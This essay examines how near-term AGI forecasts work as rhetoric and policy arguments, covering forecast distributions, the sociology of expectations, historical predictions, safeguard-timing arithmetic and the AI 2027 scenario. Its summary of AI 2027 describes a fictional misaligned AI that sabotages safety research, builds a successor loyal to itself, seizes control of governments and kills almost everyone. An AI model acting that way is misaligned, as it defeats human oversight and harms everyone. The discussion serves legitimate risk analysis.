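# Near-term AGI timelines as a rhetorical device: what placing existential risk in the near future does to public debate and policy

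## What AGI timelines are and what it means to use one rhetorically

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is a more demanding standard, meaning AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks. Researchers share no single test for AGI, and people who predict it often mean different things. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people argue about the future of AI, Fisher and Severini (2025) use the term for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence "across a range of different tasks", and they acknowledge that they mean nothing more precise. Two forecasters can agree on everything that machines will do over the next decade and still name different years for AGI, because one of them uses a less demanding definition.

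An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach that bar, or some other stated milestone. "Short timelines" usually means claims that AGI will probably, or quite possibly, arrive within about five years. Speakers often pair such a claim with one about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Connecting the two claims requires a separate argument. People who fear AGI argue that machines more capable than their makers could escape control, and that an early arrival leaves little time to prepare. Others expect AGI just as soon and look forward to it.

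### One forecast, two dates

A careful timeline gives a probability for each year, and anyone who boils it down to a single year has to choose which. An invented forecaster might write down these chances at the start of 2027:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 12% | 37% |
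| 2030 | 8% | 45% |
| 2031 | 6% | 51% |
| Later, or never | 49% | – |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028. The median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, here 2031. The forecaster can truthfully tell a journalist that 2028 is the most likely year for AGI, and tell a minister that AGI will probably not exist at the end of 2030 (a 55% chance). A headline saying that an expert expects AGI in 2028 would mislead readers without misquoting anyone, because the forecaster sees only a 25% chance that AGI will exist by the end of that year. Forecasts of technology often have this lopsided shape because there is no limit to how late a technology can arrive, only to how early. The many possible later years push the median back without changing the mode.

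A scenario is a story of how events could unfold, with a date for each event. Its author therefore has to pick a single year for an event, while a forecaster would spread the probability over many years. Readers who take that year as the author's median estimate can make the same mistake as the headline writer.

### Accuracy, belief and effect

A speaker who says that AGI is three years away is using the timeline rhetorically if they want to alarm listeners, recruit them, raise money from them or hurry them into a vote. Calling this rhetorical isn't necessarily an accusation, since people often move audiences with true statements that they sincerely believe.

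People debating AGI timelines tend to conflate three questions: whether the date is right, whether the speaker believes it, and how stating it affects the audience. Each question requires different evidence. Trends in the technology and the record of earlier forecasts both bear on whether the date is right. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the funder Open Philanthropy, studied whether people should adjust today's AI forecasts to correct for patterns in past ones. Evidence of what speakers believe, if there is any, lies in what they say in private and what they do with their own money and careers. Studying the effect on audiences requires surveys, experiments and the history of actual decisions.

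People often answer one of these questions when the argument is about another. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who in 2023 sorted those who warn about AI into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists", the latter being company heads who would profit from regulation that shut out new competitors. This is a charge about motive, and even if it were true of every such executive, we could not infer from it when AGI will arrive. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress that people in policy conversations often treat talk of AGI as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy", while the companies' scientists and engineers pursue it as an "entirely serious goal". Her testimony is evidence that they believe in the goal, but they may still fail to reach it.

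We also can't infer a forecast's effect from its accuracy or the forecaster's sincerity, because a sincere forecaster with the wrong year can change a law and an accurate one can go unheard. Close reading can't establish the effect either. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from late 2024 by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, both leading AGI developers, and finds the same rhetorical moves in each, including conceding risks within an optimistic frame. But Barkett grants that this method shows how a text works and cannot establish whether readers are persuaded, resist or respond in some other way.

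### Promises that help to fulfil themselves

A forecast's effect can bear on its accuracy, because what people do after hearing it can change whether it comes true. The sociology of expectations is the study of how statements about future technologies shape what people do now. Harro van Lente worked on the subject in the early 1990s and later co-wrote *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), an editorial that brought the field together. In Barkett's summary of their account, promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. According to Brown and Michael's *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), promises matter most before a technology reaches the market, when nobody has yet demonstrated its practical value and it still depends on continued investment. AGI is at that stage,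 unlike the AI products already on sale.

Moore's Law is a simple example. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a steady rate, and he expected this to continue. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the observation became over time an expectation and a "self-fulfilling prophecy". A chipmaker who expected rivals to keep to the schedule had to hire the engineers and pay for the factories needed to keep up. Van Gerven reports in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* that Moore grew comfortable with the term only once the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry" and no longer just recorded its progress. Expectations alone were not enough, since it also had to be physically possible to keep shrinking the components.

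Warnings can change conduct as well. Alvial-Palavicino (2015) observes in *The Future as Practice* that people present the future as an opportunity or a threat, and that both framings demand a sense of urgency. The effect of a warning is harder to predict. A government told that catastrophe is near may slow AGI development and so help prevent the catastrophe, or it may conclude that it has to build AGI before a rival does. Sociologists call both kinds of expectation performative, meaning that stating them changes what people do.

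A sociotechnical imaginary is broader than any one forecast. Jasanoff and Kim (2009) introduced the term in *Containing the Atom*, which compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology, while the South Korean state embraced "atoms for development", and they responded very differently to shocks such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In 2015 Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as visions of desirable futures that a group shares, institutions stabilise and people perform in public. Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, in *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 articles on imaginaries, point out that this definition broadened the concept to include corporations and social movements as well as nations. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society notes in *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries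 Project* that imaginaries help to justify new investment in science and technology.

In these terms, "AGI by 2028" is an expectation, and the imaginary is the shared picture in which AGI is coming anyway and only the year is in doubt. The fit is imperfect because the definition of an imaginary covers desirable futures, and hardly anyone desires extinction. Barkett's reading suggests how one imaginary can include both a desirable future and the risk of extinction. In both essays, the danger becomes another reason why the firms building AGI are indispensable to making it go well.

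### How the date acquired a warning

Early AGI timelines came with promises. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do every job that people do. The prediction is usually dated to 1965, and *This week in The History of AI*, a column on AIWS.net, traces it to his *The New Science of Management Decision*. Also in 1965, the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the war, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion and thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

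The fear Good attached to this date was of going without the machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins by declaring that human survival depends on building it early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, interprets this claim in light of the arms race and the other dangers of the time, which Good thought only better thinking could solve. Good added a proviso that later writers often left out: the machine would have to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He was already considering loss of control in 1965, but he used the near date as a reason to build the machine quickly.

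The boldest prediction appeared in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Its subtitle promised a "fascinating and fearsome reality". According to *This week in The History of AI*, the article quoted Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. The quotation comes through a journalist, which is some reason for caution.

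The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge combined the date and the catastrophe in one argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He listed physical extinction among the possibilities and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own idea. Because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, Vinge gave a range of dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online list, counts his forecast as falsified in 2023, ignoring the 2030 date. Vinge did not call for a halt. He thought competition would defeat any ban, even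 if every government in the world were in "deadly fear" of the outcome, and hoped only that people could choose better starting conditions.

Good later came to hold something like this view. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues put his idea to a use he had not given it in 1965. Their paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* started from Good's intelligence explosion and presented an institute whose purpose was to reduce the risk of one causing a catastrophe.

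The inventor Ray Kurzweil still presented the Singularity, which he understood as the fusion of human and machine intelligence, as a promise. He had already called it humanity's "destiny", and in 2005 he put it in the mid-2040s. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, instead described how a superintelligent machine might threaten humanity. Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts, concluding that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century and might come considerably sooner. Fisher and Severini doubt that the surveys were as independent of the older arguments as they looked. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and the more recent survey had a response rate of 31%. This is a fair objection to the sample, but it doesn't show how the missing experts would have answered.

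### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini find that a disagreement underlies all these dates and comes before any question of benefit or harm. Those they call "transformationalists" hold that continued AI development will profoundly change society, while sceptics doubt that it can or will. Both camps vary in how much they claim to know. Vinge and Kurzweil treat the transformation as inevitable, while Bostrom treats it as probable if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Some sceptics make long-range predictions but expect less change. Others think such predictions are worthless. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, declined to estimate AI's effects more than ten years out.

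On this account, the camps disagree mostly about non-technical questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and how anyone would recognise it, how much of the past a forecaster may extrapolate from, and whether innovation will outrun the obstacles that accumulate as the world grows more complex. Kurzweil's long quarrel with the forecaster Theodore Modis shows how hard the last question is to settle. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the history of technology, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. Data from the early part of an S-curve fit both views, because the standard formula L/(1 + e^(−k(t−m))) stays close to the exponential L·e^(k(t−m)) as long as the time t falls well before the midpoint m. Modis has had trouble with this himself. In the early 2000s he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at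 around 72%, but adoption in the United States has since passed 90%.

Fisher and Severini conclude that engineers have no special authority on such questions, and that historians and philosophers of science belong in the debate. This seems right for dates thirty or forty years away, but less convincing for short timelines. Someone who says "2028" only has to assume that the present rate of progress will continue for a few more years, not that history follows a law, and new evidence about that rate arrives every month. Fisher and Severini acknowledge that disputes over computing resources and the limits of scaling are technical. Forecasters still have to judge how far to extend a curve and what to count as general intelligence.

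Their last argument returns to performative expectations. Companies and states that believe AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to build it first, so they race. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. They argue this without measuring how much of the race the belief explains. The argument is strongest when AGI is expected soon, and by late 2026 the leading forecasts put it only a few years away, whereas most earlier predictions had put it a generation away.

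## How a near date changes the case for acting

Getting from "AGI may arrive by 2030" to "governments should act now" requires further premises. The usual argument is roughly as follows. AGI could cause a catastrophe if it arrives before adequate safeguards exist, and it could arrive within a few years. The safeguards also take years to build, so work on them has to start well before AGI exists. The evidence that would settle how near or how dangerous AGI is will probably come too late to be useful. The conclusion is that waiting for better evidence is no longer safe.

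The date matters only relative to how long the safeguard takes. A forecast of thirty years would be alarming if the safeguard took forty, and a forecast of three years leaves plenty of time for one that takes six months. The argument also assumes that the safeguard would work, but an official who hears that some event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any particular policy would change that chance. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, think this is partly why officials have made little use of forecasts.

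The case for acting depends on a premise about evidence that people often leave out. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which developers have to prepare for a risk before they have clear evidence of the capabilities behind it. With most risks, engineers can watch the harm happen and then decide how to prevent it, but they can't do that with a harm large enough to damage humanity as a whole.

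The philosopher Toby Ord gives another reason in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He expects the disagreement among forecasters to last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left. He worries that a minister who hears how uncertain the forecasts are will pick the most convenient one. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as normal because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt.

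Both arguments leave room for learning by waiting. Two more years of data would probably improve the forecasts a little and might improve the design of the safeguard a lot. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what would be lost in those two years.

### A worked example

Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build and works perfectly once it is ready. If AGI arrives without it, there is a 5% chance of catastrophe. One official wants to start today, while another wants to wait two years for better evidence before starting.

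The first official's safeguard is ready at the end of year 3 and the second's at the end of year 5. If AGI arrives before year 3, neither safeguard is ready. If it arrives after year 5, both are. The delay makes a difference only if AGI arrives in between, so:

added risk from waiting = (chance of arrival between years 3 and 5) × 5%

Here are three invented forecasts:

| Forecast | Chance of arrival before year 3 | Chance of arrival between years 3 and 5 | Risk added by waiting | Risk that remains even if work starts today |
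|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 1% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Near | 10% | 30% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Very near | 80% | 10% | 0.5% | 4% |

Waiting is seven and a half times as risky under the near forecast as under the distant one, even though the danger of the machine and the quality of the safeguard are the same in both. This is why a near date is so effective in an argument for acting now.

With the very near forecast, waiting adds only 0.5% to the risk, a third as much as with the near forecast, because AGI will probably arrive before the safeguard is ready whichever official wins. Starting today is still safer than waiting, but neither plan can remove the larger 4% risk, which is a reason to look for a safeguard that can be built faster.

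A near date strengthens the case for acting now, but a very near one weakens the case for slow measures. Many of the measures proposed against catastrophic risks are slow. A new regulator needs a law and then a staff that understands the technology, and a treaty can take many years to negotiate. Someone who predicts AGI in eighteen months and proposes a new international agency in response has to explain how the agency could be working in time.

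Sarma and colleagues face this problem in their own recommendations. They acknowledge that if the shortest credible forecasts are right, many of the preparations they describe may not mature in time, but call this "an argument for urgency" and not an argument against preparing. I would be more comfortable with this if they meant only quick preparations, which they do say deserve priority. They also describe the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 as having "limited operational consequence". But a safeguard that takes three years to build, begun at the start of 2027, would be ready for AGI in 2030 and not for AGI in 2027.

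Two forecasts can imply the same added risk from waiting but opposite advice about whether a three-year project is worth much. Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, by which he means AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. He gives it a 10% chance of arriving within three years and about a 20% chance within five. That leaves about 10% for the period in between, so waiting adds 0.5% to the risk, as in the very near case. But a safeguard begun today would be ready after year 3, and 90% of the probability lies beyond that point on Ord's forecast, compared with only 20% in the very near case.

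Ord makes the same point with books, which he reckons need about five years to have a real impact, counting the time to plan, sell, write and publish them. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, a book keeps 80% of its value. That discount is fairly small, and a project with large enough benefits is easily still worth doing. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, but he is now glad he wrote it.

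He advises hedging, which here means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He thinks governments and universities do too little of this. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may do too much, and may be betting on an early date when they think they are only insuring against one. That bet has some merit, because fewer people work on the problem now than probably will later, so each may count for more, and because it is easier to design a policy for a world that still looks like the present one.

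### Does preparing too little cost more than preparing too much?

Many people who don't trust any particular forecast still argue for preparing early. They reason that the result could be a disaster if AGI arrives and nobody has prepared, whereas preparing for AGI that doesn't arrive would only waste some money.

Sarma and colleagues set out both sides of this argument in a report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers directed and checked. In favour of acting early, they imagine transformative AI arriving in the early 2030s, with no safeguards on dangerous capabilities and no coherent regulation in place. If it arrives in 2050 instead, those who acted early will have spent money on trained staff and on ways to test and monitor AI systems, both of which are useful anyway.

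Sarma and colleagues' case against acting begins with opportunity costs. Resources that a government spends on a speculative scenario can't go to present problems or to getting the benefits of AI sooner. Bad regulation may also entrench large companies, which can afford lawyers to deal with it when startups often can't. It may obstruct open-source development or cripple defensive uses of the AI tools that people already have. Some of these harms are impossible to measure, since nobody can count innovations that were never attempted. Sarma and colleagues think people underweight such harms because they are diffuse and delayed, while a catastrophe is vivid.

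They add that, taken to extremes, the argument can justify "almost any level of precautionary spending". A little algebra shows why. Let C be the cost of building the safeguard now, L the loss from a catastrophe, and q the chance that two years of evidence would show the safeguard to be unnecessary. Leaving aside any other benefits of waiting, it is the better choice when

q × C > (added risk from waiting) × L

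If the added risk is 1.5%, as on the near forecast, and q is one half, waiting makes sense only if the safeguard costs more than 3% of the loss. For a loss of $10 trillion, that threshold is $300 billion, and a finance ministry could debate whether the safeguard was worth it. On the distant forecast, the threshold falls to $40 billion. But there is no agreed price for human extinction. Anyone who sets the loss high enough can justify any safeguard cost on either forecast, so the date no longer affects the decision.

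One reply is that a huge L doesn't make every safeguard a good buy. Two safeguards against the same catastrophe have the same L, so we can compare them by how much each reduces the risk per dollar. I think this answers the objection when the choice is between safeguards, but it doesn't settle how much a government should spend on safeguards in total, or how to weigh preventing extinction against funding hospitals.

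Sarma and colleagues reply by looking for measures worth having whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise inside government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. This answers most of the objection, because a measure that is still worthwhile in 2050 doesn't need a catastrophe in 2030 to justify it. But the money could still be spent on other things, and the argument doesn't cover measures that would be very costly if AGI turned out to be far away, which are the ones people disagree about most.

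In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026), who has led large surveys of AI researchers, dismisses the worry about overregulating AI, calling the stakes "minuscule" beside those of underregulation. She expects that botched rules would very often just slow AI down by accident, which she considers similarly minor. She compares refusing to halt AI for fear of never restarting to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can't get warm again. She thinks a halt would be easy to reverse, since people who believe AI is so valuable are unlikely to forget about it.

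If a halt could become permanent, both mistakes would be irreversible and the argument would lose much of its force. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, makes this case. It argues that AI progress depends on investment that feeds on its own momentum, and that a pause would probably scare off investors and bring on an "AI winter", a long period in which money and interest dry up. It also treats never building superintelligence as a worse fate than a moderate existential risk. Many people would reject that value judgement, and the prediction about investors is speculative. But Grace's reply also depends on a prediction, that an industry which has stopped can start again within a reasonable time.

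The disagreement is much narrower than it sounds. wolajacy's argument is about pauses and has no bearing on whether a government should hire people who can test AI models. Sarma and colleagues criticise the asymmetry but use it themselves when they discuss security. They write that policies against dangerous capabilities should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a government caught unprepared would lose far more than one that built its testing facilities too early. That seems right to me for a cheap measure like this one. Anyone who applies the same reasoning to an expensive measure has to show that its costs are still small compared with the losses from being unprepared.

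### Doing without the date

If a policy is worthwhile no matter when AGI arrives, its supporters could argue for it without giving a date. This would spare them many arguments about forecasting, and some have tried it.

Helen Toner has pointed out that even "long" timelines have become short. In Ord's summary of her essay, people with short timelines before ChatGPT expected advanced AI in perhaps ten to twenty years and argued for starting early because preparation could take a long time. Their opponents saw no sign of it arriving in the next thirty years and thought preparing was premature. Many defenders of long timelines now expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years, as people with short timelines did before. Anyone who accepted the old argument for preparing early therefore has reason to prepare under either side's current timeline.

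This is a good argument for beginning slow work, such as training specialists or founding a research field. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance, a term Ord didn't understand. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. But AGI arriving in twenty years gives no reason to hurry. In the worked example, it belongs with the distant forecast, where a two-year delay adds only 0.2%. Toner's point therefore doesn't justify emergency legislation this year by itself. Long timelines also haven't shortened for everyone. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047.

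Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares decline to give a date. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they write that it might take another ten years or that a breakthrough might come tomorrow. They claim no special knowledge but still want humanity to react soon, because progress has surprised even good forecasters. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did it in July of that year.

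One surprise is weak evidence, but there have been others. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a collection of competition problems, and the superforecasters did worst. This is a reason to doubt anyone who confidently rules out an early arrival. It is weaker evidence about when AI will be able to do everything else, since AI can pass a test years before it can do the job that the test imitates. Yudkowsky and Soares also still rely on timelines to some extent. "It could be soon" is a forecast, though an imprecise one, and their argument would fail if it were false.

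The same is true of a bolder claim from PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause on developing more capable models. Its leader has argued that the risk of catastrophe has been too high and too close for years, and that a strong policy shouldn't depend on the latest forecast. If a plan has to change every time a company releases a new model, it was probably too fragile. People who follow the forecasts too closely abandon good projects that would peak in 2029 for hurried ones that achieve less, even over the shorter period.

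This last observation fits Ord's arithmetic. A project that would finish too late if AGI arrives early can still be worth more than a bad project that would finish in time. The case for a pause doesn't depend on whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2032, but it does depend on the decade. If everybody knew that AGI was fifty years away, a pause today would give up many years of benefits to prevent something that couldn't yet happen. A campaigner who says AGI is "too close" is therefore making a rough claim about its date, and needs a forecast to support that claim to a listener who doesn't already think the risk is close.

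Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, come from the opposite direction to a policy that doesn't depend on AGI being near. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because businesses had to reorganise around them. They don't rule out superintelligence, but they reject a sudden takeoff within a few years. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of a debate between Kapoor and the forecaster Eli Lifland in May 2025, they also argue that a more capable AI system isn't necessarily more powerful, because its power depends on who deploys it and under what rules. They therefore prioritise reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb the harm AI systems do.

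Resilience helps with harms from many sources and doesn't require anyone to foresee which will come first. It would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. But building it also takes time. Sarma and colleagues would let governments wait for visible effects on jobs before activating support for workers, but they warn that the programmes must be set up beforehand, because unemployment insurance and retraining take years of legislation and administration. If AI displaced much of the workforce within two years, those measures would be slow too. Narayanan and Kapoor have less reason to worry about this because they expect disruption to unfold over decades. Their policy is sensible on most timelines, but their confidence that it's enough depends on disruption being that slow.

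Lifland, on the other side of the debate, co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. He and Kapoor nonetheless agreed that governments should make the capabilities of AI models more transparent and build up their capacity to deal with shocks such as sudden job losses. They could agree on this without settling the date, but not on how much to spend on understanding the inner workings of AI models, which is far more pressing if those models might soon be superintelligent.

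### Safeguards that could be ready at any time

Shah and colleagues respond differently to an uncertain date. They are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible by 2030, so they want "anytime" safety measures, which developers could put in place quickly if necessary. Such measures need to fit easily into the way companies already train and run their models, as better oversight in training and monitoring for dangerous behaviour do. They acknowledge that some other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time.

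The worked example shows when the trade is worth making. Suppose a rougher safeguard takes one year and removes only half the danger, and that AGI is certain to arrive eventually. In the very near case, let 30 of the 80 percentage points before year 3 fall in the first year. Then:

- the rough safeguard covers the remaining 70% of arrivals and lowers the risk by 70% × 5% × ½ = 1.75 percentage points
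- the perfect one covers only the 20% that come after year 3, and lowers it by 20% × 5% = 1 point

In the near case, with a 2% chance of arrival in the first year, the rough safeguard lowers the risk by 2.45 points and the perfect one by 4.5. So the rough one is better only if AGI is very near. A developer who doesn't know which case applies has good reason to build the rough one first and keep working on the other, if there is money for both.

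Shah and colleagues still use a forecast. They prefer quick measures because AGI may come soon, and they suggest timing the preparation of defences against misuse by when a model is likely to reach a dangerous capability. They also assume what they call approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities shouldn't leap ahead without warning as developers add computing power and research effort. If that holds, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of models and correct them before the next. The assumption would fail if an AI system that could do all economically valuable work suddenly appeared, and they admit that in such a case somebody would probably have missed a major problem.

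A company also can't put the rest of society's safeguards in place at short notice. Shah and colleagues cover only technical measures and say that effective governance has to complement them. Governments have a poor record of reacting quickly when AI reaches a milestone. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were supposed to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They attribute this to disputes over what each milestone means when it happens. They therefore recommend watching indicators without committing to automatic responses, which is realistic but leaves open who will act and when.

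### Different odds, and a date that can move

In November 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who has long expected slower progress. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel had expected a debate, but he reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that, despite their different odds, they agreed on far more than he thought they would.

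Erdil and Kokotajlo differed mainly over whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research without more computing power. Erdil accepts that this could happen, perhaps producing ten years of progress in six months, but doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence in it. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects progress to accelerate after that.

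Both nevertheless thought the situation serious enough to need a real plan, and both wanted the United States to stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary. We should expect this agreement because, with a 5% chance of catastrophe, their odds give risks of 1% and at least 2.5%, and any measure worth taking against the smaller risk is also worth taking against the larger. They can disagree only about measures whose drawbacks are justified by the larger risk but not by the smaller one.

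A pause may be one of those. Erdil thinks it is too early for one, while Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. The odds can't explain all of their disagreement, because they also argued about how well future AI systems would treat people. That part is about the 5%, and a better forecast of the date wouldn't resolve it.

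Officials can also try to change the date rather than only guess at it. Suppose that, in the very near case, a pause delays every possible arrival by two years. Only arrivals that would have come in the first year now come before the three-year safeguard is ready, so the chance of an unprotected arrival drops from 80% to 30%, and the risk from 4% to 1.5%. The pause makes the slow safeguard, which was nearly useless without it, worth building.

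Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants AI companies to pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Without the pause, he argues, superintelligence could arrive before that protection is in place. China could then steal it while it was still improving, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

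Kokotajlo and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project have written a longer plan for delaying superintelligence, "AI 2040: Plan A", which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, his colleague Lifland (2026) responds to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called for pacing AI development but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes that the two countries probably have to coordinate.

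A very near date seemed to rule out a treaty with China, which would be slow to negotiate. Lifland proposes pausing AI development as soon as possible, before any agreement, both to buy time for the talks and to show that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. The plan depends on a government being able to stop its own companies faster than it can agree a treaty with a rival.

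## How a dated scenario persuades: the example of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published online on 3 April 2025, tells a story, which gives people more to picture than a probability for each year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project and wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

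The story begins in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants. By early 2026, AI systems are speeding up software research by half at OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American developer is ahead. In early 2027 they do nearly all of OpenBrain's coding, and China steals the company's best model. With a rival only months behind, OpenBrain keeps going at full speed. Its AI systems improve the systems that do the research, and by the end of the year they are superintelligent. They are also misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend. Staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

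The story splits at this vote. If the committee votes to race, the AI builds a successor loyal to itself, robots build factories that build more robots, and the United States and China sign a deal that, without their knowing it, puts misaligned AI in charge of both countries. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer design, which happens to work. Even this ending is not a happy one, because power passes to fewer than a hundred technology magnates and American officials, as Alexander described in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), the post announcing the scenario on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

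The AI 2027 team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people. In the foreword, they call their goal "predictive accuracy" and say the scenario is not a recommendation.

The AI 2027 team also wanted readers to find the scenario convincing. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, Lifland said that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and that more people finish reading it. Alexander hoped it would "make our 3-5 year timeline feel plausible", or at least get people to say exactly where they disagreed. A team can want its forecast to be both accurate and widely believed, but this one chose the form partly for its effect on readers,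 so it is fair to ask how much of that effect comes from evidence.

### Why a detailed story is easier to believe

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The combination can't be likelier than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

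The invasion gave the analysts a reason why relations might break down, and AI 2027 is full of such reasons. It is easier to imagine AI taking control by 2030 once China has stolen a model and a frightened committee has voted to keep racing. Each added event makes the story easier to follow but the exact sequence less likely.

Such details can still teach a reader something. An analyst who had never thought of Poland could reasonably raise their estimate of a diplomatic break after hearing about an invasion. The experiment shows that the two groups' estimates can't both be right, but not which were closer to the truth. A reader who had never considered that a government might steal an AI model has learned of a real possibility from AI 2027, and so has good reason to think a race more likely than before. But they shouldn't think a theft and a race together more likely than a race of any kind.

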